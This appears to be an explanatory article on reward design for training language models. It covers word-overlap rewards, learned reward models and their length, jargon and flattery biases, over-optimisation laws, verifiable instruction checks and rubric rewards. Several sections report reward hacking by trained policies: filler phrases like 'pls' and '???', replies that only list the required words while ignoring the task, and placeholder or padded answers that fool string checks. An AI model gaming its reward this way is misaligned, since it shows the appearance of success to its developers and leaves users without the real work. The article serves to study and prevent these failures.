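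The repetition term is still useful now that language models often do the scoring. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a small model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on rubric rewards, in which a language model checks each text against a written list of criteria. A modified method that used pairwise comparisons and ordered the training material lowered it to 7.5.

### Word overlap with better references

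The main follow-up, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), returned to counting shared words. It used BLEU, a machine translation score that measures what share of a reply's sequences of one to four words also appear in a reference, with a deduction for replies that are too short. The paper first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU picked the preferred reply 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two learned reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply.

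The researchers then trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the smaller of the two reward models as the reward. A language model judged the outputs, and the figures are averages over four benchmarks.

| Model | Before | BLEU reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

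Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone. Unlike Kim and Seo, Chang and colleagues also had people compare outputs, using 120 pairs. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors of the study, but they didn't know which model had written which answer. These results modestly support the claim that the two rewards are equally good, which is more support than the earlier formulas had.

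It is not obvious why training on BLEU worked here when training on ROUGE had produced fragments eight years earlier. Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Training was also short, with one pass through 5,000 prompts, four at a time, for a total of 1,250 updates. Kim and Seo's length reward was still doing well at around that point. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a longer run would be a harder test of BLEU.

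The references matter at least as much as the formula. When a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a single reference for each prompt, BLEU matched human preferences more than 72% of the time. With references from a half-billion-parameter model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the rate for always choosing the longer reply.

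## Reward models learned from human comparisons

In the hand-written rewards described so far, a person decided which features of a text counted and by how much. A reward model is instead trained to produce scores that agree as closely as possible with people's comparisons.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives the usual starting point, a formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge picks it over another item is its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength of reply i as exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is its score, gives

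probability that people prefer i to j = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

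For each comparison, the loss is

−log(probability that the formula gives to the reply people chose)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Fitting adjusts the scoring function to minimize the average loss.

### Fitting the weights of "exciting" and "boring"

The same procedure can set the weights in the exciting/boring reward. Start with the presence reward's weights of +1 and −1, and suppose that readers make three comparisons among the museum replies, choosing A over B, D over C, and A over D. Each comparison pushes the weights by

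(1 − predicted probability) × (winner's features − loser's features)

A feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. Each training update changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the change is large when the prediction was badly wrong.

| Winner and loser | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss | Push on "exciting" | Push on "boring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
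| A over B | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | −0.73 | 0 |
| D over C | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| A over D | +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.27 |

The average push is −0.54 on "exciting" and +0.20 on "boring". Adding it changes the weights to 0.46 and −0.80, and the average loss falls from 1.25 to 0.94. After three more updates, the weights are −0.70 and −0.48. Reply A then scores 0, D scores −0.48, and B and C both score −0.70. This matches the reader's order except that B and C are tied.

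Three labels were enough to reverse a weight the author had got wrong. But the new weight reflects an accident of the sample, in which both replies containing "exciting" were bad, so the fitted rule deducts 0.70 points from an accurate reply that calls the tank engine exciting.

Fitting also can't separate replies that contain neither word. "The museum is open on Mondays" is false, but it scores zero, the same as A. Because the two replies have identical features, comparing them changes neither weight, and the loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however many readers choose A. Most pairs would be like this, because most replies contain neither word.

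*Reward Model Training Demo*, a teaching page from Oakland University, fits a linear score of the same kind. Its artificial labels follow a hidden rule that weights correctness and safety more heavily than length. A linear model can recover such a rule only if someone supplies features that already contain information about correctness.

A neural network can learn its own features. In the standard design that Lambert describes, developers give a language model the prompt and reply together and add a small layer that turns its internal representation at the last token into one score. That layer still computes a weighted sum, but the numbers it adds up depend on the whole text. The word "boring" can therefore affect the score differently in "never boring", and a reply can score well for one prompt and badly for another. The labels correct bad weights, and the network makes it possible to tell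 reply A from the false reply about Mondays, provided that the opening days appear in the prompt or in the network's earlier training data.

### Summaries chosen by ROUGE and by a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) directly tested a learned reward against a hand-written one in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They fitted reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and used them to train summarising models, with a KL penalty.

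In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the smaller trained model's summary to the Reddit user's own. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for part of their success. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's rate by about five points, to about 65%.

To compare the rewards themselves, the researchers used best-of-n sampling, which selects strongly for a reward without further training. They had one imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked with fewer summaries to choose from, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the three reward models they tried. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each candidate with the human summary, which the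 reward models did not receive.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each score agreed with a labeller's choice between two summaries from the same model.

| Predictor | Summaries from the imitation model | Summaries from the model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
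| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, though the 60.4% is uncertain by about six points. ROUGE did no better than length on the first set of summaries, and no better than chance on the second. Other checks suggest that the reward model was using meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. This swap would barely change a ROUGE score, since almost all the words stay the same.

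The reward models gave credit for stock phrases. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original 66% of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit ask for advice, so the phrase was probably associated with better summaries in the training data. The larger model made this mistake only 26% of the time, but it did worse on a test that compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

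These models are old, and their advantage over word overlap may now be smaller for some tasks. In the BLEUBERI tests, BLEU with good references did nearly as well as two learned reward models. Collecting the summary comparisons also took labellers thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

### Training too hard against a learned reward

A reward model learns from texts that people have compared, but training can lead the policy to produce texts unlike any of them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers' ratings rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. With the weakest penalty, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

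"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes eight summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model was about 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the paper's main models. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain "pls", "negatively effecting" and "???". Nobody had chosen to reward these phrases, but the policy repeated them much as GPT-2 repeated "amazing" when Khalifa and colleagues rewarded that word. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so the learned reward still partly reflected what it was meant to measure.

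Measuring this decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

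Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let m and k be positive constants that they fitted separately for each method. The gold score followed these curves:

after best-of-n sampling: d · (m − k · d)

after reinforcement learning: d · (m − k · log d)

Under both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. With best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = m/(2k) and the gain vanishes at d = m/k, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(m/k − 1) and the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Past the peak, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

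Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In these experiments the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from diverging too far but didn't produce a better policy at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

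Since the gold score eventually fell, the proxy's errors can't have been simple random noise. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting texts with high proxy scores would then partly select for noise that happened to be high. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the gold score would rise by only half as much as the proxy score. But a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average.

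Studies after 2022 found over-optimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL budget, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Like the 2022 study, both used models as judges, so the main evidence here that people see the same decline comes from the summaries.

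### How much of the reward is length

Over-optimisation would be easier to prevent if developers knew which features of a text affected a reward model's score. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined one of the simplest, length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with learned rewards on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD uses synthetic labels for conversations.

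To separate length from everything else, they sorted replies into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from moving to a longer group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length:

1 − |length / target length − 1|

A set of simulated annotators, which ran on OpenAI models, compared each trained model with the one it started from.

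| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer replies. The effect was smaller on Stack, perhaps partly because replies there were already close to the length limit. A more serious problem for the learned reward models is that a formula based only on reply length matched their win rates in all three settings.

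The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained on the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight replies from the original model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. Kim and Seo's later experiments, where a length reward eventually made answers worse, are another reason not to treat length as an adequate substitute.

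### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) produced something close to a scored word list for each of ten open reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

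Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. "Love" and "wonder" were near the top for one, while "freedom" came first for the other. The model that put "freedom" first scored "LOVE" at 3.25, "Love" at 2.67 and "love" at 2.28, so capitalization alone changed the score by almost a point. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this tendency remained significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. They suspect it comes from the language models underlying the reward models.

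A reward model can score the same word differently depending on the question. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, words with negative meanings tended to score higher than positive ones. The exciting/boring function would deduct the same amount for "boring" whatever the question.

Some of the learned penalties were disturbing. The model that scored "freedom" highly gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, among fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the unsafe replies that raters reject. If so, the model made the same error as the fitted rule for "exciting" by penalising a word that happened to accompany bad text.

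The researchers also compared the models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. The visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names, so the 0.29 figure is weak evidence about ordinary chatbot replies. The disagreement among the models is harder to attribute to the study's design, because they all scored the same items under the same prompt.

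One-word answers are also far from normal use. To test longer text, the researchers ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the reward. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" includes "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It scored 9.7, while the highest-scoring single word for the greatest thing ever scored 4.6 on the same model. A KL penalty would greatly reduce the total reward for such a string, but the reward model by itself did not score it as bad writing.

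### Changing the style and keeping the content

A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that length raised the reward, because longer answers may also contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each reply to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user, or vaguer. The researchers then had that version rewritten to remove the feature, so that both replies in a pair were rewrites.

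For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them directly. On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

- **Lists.** Models gave the list version the better score 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases.
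- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, usually because they favoured the version with more jargon or less specific claims.
- **Flattery.** The reward models favoured it about as often as people did. The commercial models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The tests used short, single-sentence questions or questions written for the tests, so the percentages may differ for long conversations. Still, this design gives better evidence that the style itself affected the score than an ordinary correlation would.

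A robust reward model should also rank responses the same way after a harmless rewording. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of RewardBench in ways that should leave the meaning, or at least the correct ranking, unchanged. All the leading reward models it tested were brittle under minor changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the resulting drops in accuracy as large. Machine-learning models wrote some of the paraphrases in *reWordBench*, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so a few of the apparent errors may reflect real changes of meaning.

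### When the raters have the same bias

Some of these preferences come from the raters. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at pairs where only one reply had a given feature. Raters chose the reply with a list in 65.5% of such pairs and the reply with jargon in 54.4%. The replies also differed in other ways, so these figures don't measure a taste for lists or jargon alone, but a reward model could still learn to favor both from the labels.

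A model that matched the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score the version with jargon only log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, higher. If the two versions were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would always get the higher score, even though the model predicted that only 54.4% of people would choose it. An audit that counts which version scores higher would therefore record a preference of 100%. This difference could explain some of the disagreement in the style tests.

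Reinforcement learning exaggerates the preference in a similar way. Under the formula for the best policy, an advantage of 0.18 at β = 0.1 multiplies the relative probability of replies with jargon by about 5.8. If half of the original model's replies contained jargon, 85% would contain it after training. The raters' 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to an advantage of 0.64, which would raise the share of replies with lists from 50% to 99.8%. The calculation assumes that the replies are otherwise equally good, and a real run would stop short of the optimum. Still, it shows that a reward model can accurately reproduce a mild human preference and training with it can still produce a chatbot that uses lists in nearly every reply.

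Other biases in reward models go beyond those the raters showed. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries and asked other people to compare the two versions. When the improved version was longer, people and the larger reward model each favoured it about 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people favoured it about 76% of the time and the reward model slightly less than two thirds. The raters may have leaned towards longer summaries, but the model did so more strongly. Reward models also differed greatly from people in how they ranked references to identity groups on EloEverything. Visitors to the site ranked "Black people" about 200th among some 7,500 items, while its average rank across the reward models was about 6,600th.

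These two kinds of bias need different treatment. Fitting the reward model better can remove a preference that the model added, but if raters choose flattering replies, a more accurate model will reproduce that preference more closely. Developers would then have to change the instructions to raters or decide that some of the raters' preferences shouldn't count.

### How well the remedies work

Reward models become more accurate with more data and larger networks, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

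Another approach is to remove the unwanted pattern from the data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their comparisons so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Augmenting the data worked better, reducing the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. Changes to reinforcement learning itself, such as a stronger KL penalty or a deduction for length, reduced the growth in length in some settings but never eliminated it. The resulting replies usually did worse in comparisons with those from standard training.

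More recent repairs did less damage to accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature always lost. After further training on these pairs, the average gap between how often models and people favoured that version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Disagreement with the human majority on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

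*reWordBench* reports that regularisation, an added constraint during fitting, made reward models' scores more consistent when text was reworded. Policies trained with these reward models also wrote better replies, according to language-model judges. This is encouraging because a reward model could become more consistent just by becoming less sensitive, which would be unlikely to improve the policy.

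Correcting for one feature doesn't stop over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but win rates still fell with too much training, and the correction may have made the problem worse. Developers also have to know about a feature before they can correct for it, and few people would have thought to test for "pls".

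Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, without having to predict which bad behaviour will appear next. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from policies trained with one reward model, then used the results to train the next one. More than 8,000 of the comparisons used to train their final reward model came from two such policies. They didn't test how much this step helped by itself, and it requires people to keep reading model outputs as training continues.

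## Tasks where a word check is the right reward

Developers kept writing rules after reward models became common because rules are better for checking some requirements. If a user asks for a museum recommendation that contains the word "exciting", a program can search for the word instead of predicting whether readers would think it is there. A reward based on a direct check, such as for a required word or a correct answer, is called a verifiable reward.

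A word check is the right reward only when it tests the requirement itself and not just a sign of it. The same line of Python can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. With the original museum prompt, "exciting" was a poor sign of a lively reply. If the prompt also says "use the word 'exciting'", the presence reward correctly scores all four replies on that instruction, which only B and C follow. It still doesn't check anything else, such as B's false closing time.

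Training also has less to change when the prompt asks for the word. For GPT-2, always including "amazing" required a KL divergence of 6.9. A chat model usually includes a word when asked. If it does so 80% of the time, always including the word requires a divergence of only log(1/0.8), or 0.22.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from such requirements. It has 25 types of instruction, each checked by a short program. Three types concern words directly: include these keywords, use this word a given number of times, and don't use these words. Others set the number of paragraphs, ban commas or require a title in double angle brackets. Zhou and colleagues avoided instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for judging them is unclear.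 For the same reason, they would have to exclude a request for an exciting reply, but could include a request to use the word "exciting".

The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1%.

Even these checks make mistakes. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and a plain string match then fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a looser score, under which a reply passes if any of eight versions of it does. The versions come from removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. But a reply that broke a word limit can then pass, since dropping a line makes it shorter. The choice of score made little difference for GPT-4, which got 79.3% on the looser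 one.

Answer keys have a similar problem. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* describes 4,822 press-release records, 197 of which spell the Afghan province Paktia as "Paktya". A plain comparison marks a correct answer wrong whenever the key has the other spelling. The post's remedy is a short table of alternative spellings, which works because there are few enough to list, unlike the ways of writing a dull sentence.

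### Does the skill carry over to new instructions?

By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 instruction types without learning to follow precise instructions in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new instruction types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50%.

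They then trained models with GRPO, using the checking programs as the reward. They took prompts from a public dataset and added up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 further types that don't appear in IFBench. One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open chat model that had already undergone preference training. Its accuracy on IFEval's keyword instructions rose from 79.3% to 95.4%. On IFBench's word-manipulation category, which it had not been trained on, it rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

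Much of the skill transfers, but not all of it. Leaving keyword or length instructions out of training lowered IFEval scores more than leaving out instructions about capital letters or formatting. The range of numbers in the training instructions also mattered. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the whole range.

The checks have this effect only when they supply the reward during live training. Pyatkin and colleagues also used them to pair good and bad stored replies, then trained on the pairs. Starting from the same model, this method scored 79.7% on IFEval, against 89.7% for live training with GRPO. The IFBench scores were much closer, at 29.3% and 30.6%.

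### Following the instruction and skipping the task

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also requires the word "interview" at least five times, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", at least 972 words, and at least six highlighted sections. The over-trained model's reply, as printed, only repeats those five words in bold. It resembles the GPT-2 samples that repeated "amazing", except that this prompt asked for the words. No check covered whether the reply answered the pricing question.

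The researchers removed the constraint from each prompt and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the replies answered what was left. It rated replies from before the training higher than those from after. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet won't be the best summary, and the judge wasn't shown that rule. But general chat quality also fell, as the AlpacaEval column shows.

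| Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded by the checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded by the checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The last row comes from a combined reward. For a prompt with one constraint worth one point, it works like this:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
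| Follows the constraint, and the reward model scores it above 7 | 2 |
| Follows the constraint, and the reward model scores it 7 or below | 0.5 |
| Breaks the constraint | 0 |

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A bare list of required words still gets a higher reward than an excellent answer that omits one of them. But once some replies in a GRPO group get a reward of 2, the list usually scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely.

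The combined reward restored most of the lost chat quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. Some of the difference may come from less training, because the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and the usual runs about 2,000.

### Catching the shortcut

An IFEval score can't reveal this problem, because the benchmark uses the same kind of check as the training. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model can reply with exactly `<<title>>` and get the point, because the program finds a pair of brackets with something between them.

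The researchers wrote a separate set of prompts, which they call trip wires, to invite such shortcuts. A program checks each reply for known tricks: copying a placeholder, producing a list of empty entries, repeating something trivial to reach a count (as in "p p p"), or copying section markers with no section. The hack rate is the share of these replies that show at least one trick. These checks also match strings, but they remain usable because they never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to get round them. They only find tricks that somebody thought of, so the true rate of shortcuts could be higher.

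When Guo and colleagues trained on the programmed checks alone, the hack rate reached as high as 65.7%. They added IntentCheck, which uses a language model to work out what the user wanted and judge whether the reply provides it. The reward is 1 if the reply passes this judgement and every other check, and 0 otherwise. They report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The best model trained with IntentCheck scored 87.4% on IFEval. A run without it scored 90.0% but had a high hack rate, so the last few points on IFEval may be worth less than they appear.

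Guo and colleagues also conclude that a KL penalty can't effectively prevent the hacking, but their evidence is thin. The penalty's weight was 0.005 in the test where they state it. At that weight, a reply that the original model would write one time in a million loses only 0.07 points, while passing the check earns a full point. A heavier penalty might have reduced the hacking more.

Their choice of training prompts also mattered. They had a model attempt each instruction eight times and kept only the instructions it passed one to four times. An instruction that every reply fails provides no training signal. Including the instructions that were too hard lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.1%.

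Language-model judges and programs seem to be good at different things. *VerIF* (2025) combined the two, and its model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the programs and 74.7% without the judge. On CFBench, another test of following constraints, removing the judge lowered the score by 13 points, while removing the programs left it about the same (73, up from 72). A sensible division is to have a program count the words and a language model judge whether the text is meaningful.

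### Mathematics and code

In the best-known use of verifiable rewards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer, given in a required format, with the known answer. For competition programming, software ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, checked that the model had put its reasoning between a particular pair of tags. A string check was the right reward for this because DeepSeek wanted exactly those tags.

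DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models also takes computing power and complicates the process. With only rule-based rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

During that training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while rechecking its work, although nobody had rewarded the word. The reward for right answers had produced a kind of reasoning, and the word came with it. By contrast, siirl's sample function directly rewards the words "because", "therefore" and "thus". A developer who started rewarding "wait" would have no reason to expect this to produce right answers.

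Outside mathematics and code, the rules took R1-Zero only so far. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added two reward models:

- **Helpfulness.** It learned from 66,000 pairs of replies. The preferences came from DeepSeek's own V3 model, which judged each pair four times with the order varied at random. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths overall.
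- **Safety.** It learned from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe.

In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It used rule-based rewards for mathematics and code throughout the stage.

DeepSeek dealt with the language mixing by adding a reward that really does count words:

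language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language slightly lowered the model's performance, but the developers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward is about as crude as the exciting/boring function, but it measures what DeepSeek wanted. Even a well-aimed rule can reduce accuracy, and the developers accepted that small loss knowingly, which is easier when the rule is one line long.

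### "Exciting" as a rubric

Checking for required words or matching an answer key misses most of what people want from a museum recommendation. A rubric reward, in which a language model checks answers against written criteria, is a compromise between a program and a reward model. IntentCheck is close to a rubric with one very general criterion, as is Unsloth's rule about answers that sound "too robotic."

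Suppose the author of the exciting/boring function replaces it with three questions for the museum prompt, worth a point each:

1. Does the reply name something particular to this museum that a visitor can see or do?
2. Does it describe the visit vividly enough for a reader to picture it?
3. Does it give the opening days and hours, correctly?

| Reply | Particular | Vivid | Days and hours | Total | Advantage |
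|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tank engine, full hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.35 |
| B: "something for everyone", false hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| C: "exciting" five times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D: signal box, days only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.58 |

The rubric orders five of the six pairs as the reader did and ties B with C. The presence reward gave A and D negative advantages and B and C positive ones, so all four signs have changed. The word "exciting" no longer affects the score by itself, and "never boring" doesn't lower D's score.

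The improvement depends on how the questions are worded and what the judge knows. If the third question asked only whether the reply avoids false statements about opening times, C would pass by not mentioning them, and D would tie with A. The judge also needs to be given the opening hours and a list of the museum's attractions. Without the list, a reply that falsely promises visitors a turn at driving the engine could pass the first two questions. The second question still requires a judgement of taste, so another language model might answer it differently.

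Several specific questions seem to work better than one general question. Guo and colleagues broke their language-model criteria into checklists. When they used a single question instead, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% on IFEval, down from 83.7%, and its average over twelve general benchmarks was about three points lower.

### How rubric training goes wrong

A rubric is still a proxy, and the policy can learn what its judge overlooks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* shows this in creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an existing method called Rubrics as Rewards. A judge scored each story from 0 to 1 using the whole rubric, which had 13 criteria, including plot, pacing, dialogue and originality.

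The score climbed steadily until it was close to its maximum. The stories' win rate against those of the original model fluctuated without consistent improvement after the first few hundred steps. Repetition rose, as mentioned earlier, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In one sentence about a reporter, the words "covered small-town oddities for" are followed by a string of meaningless characters instead of a noun. Any reader would notice this at once, but training on the judge's scores had not removed it.

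Over-optimisation also occurred when the researchers trained several models for 200 steps on one criterion each, such as character development, which most writing teachers would endorse. Each model kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

Ordinary rubric training still helped somewhat. On one benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the model trained this way won 57.5% of comparisons with the original. The researchers' own method did better by changing two things. First, the judge compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Second, training adds a new criterion every 100 steps, which takes half the total weight while the earlier ones share the other half.

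One argument for judging criteria separately is statistical. If a judge gives one overall verdict on K equally weighted criteria, a difference in originality is multiplied by 1/K before it affects the verdict. Information depends on the square of that factor, so the verdict carries roughly 1/K² as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone. That is 1/9 for the three museum questions and 1/169 for 13 criteria. This assumes that the judge is equally reliable in both kinds of comparison. Separate judgements also take more work, since 13 criteria need 13 comparisons for every pair of stories.

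The researchers tested the two changes separately, and repeated most of the tests on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health.

| Training | Stories: win rate against the original model | HealthBench: gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All criteria at once, compared in pairs | 69.6% | not listed |
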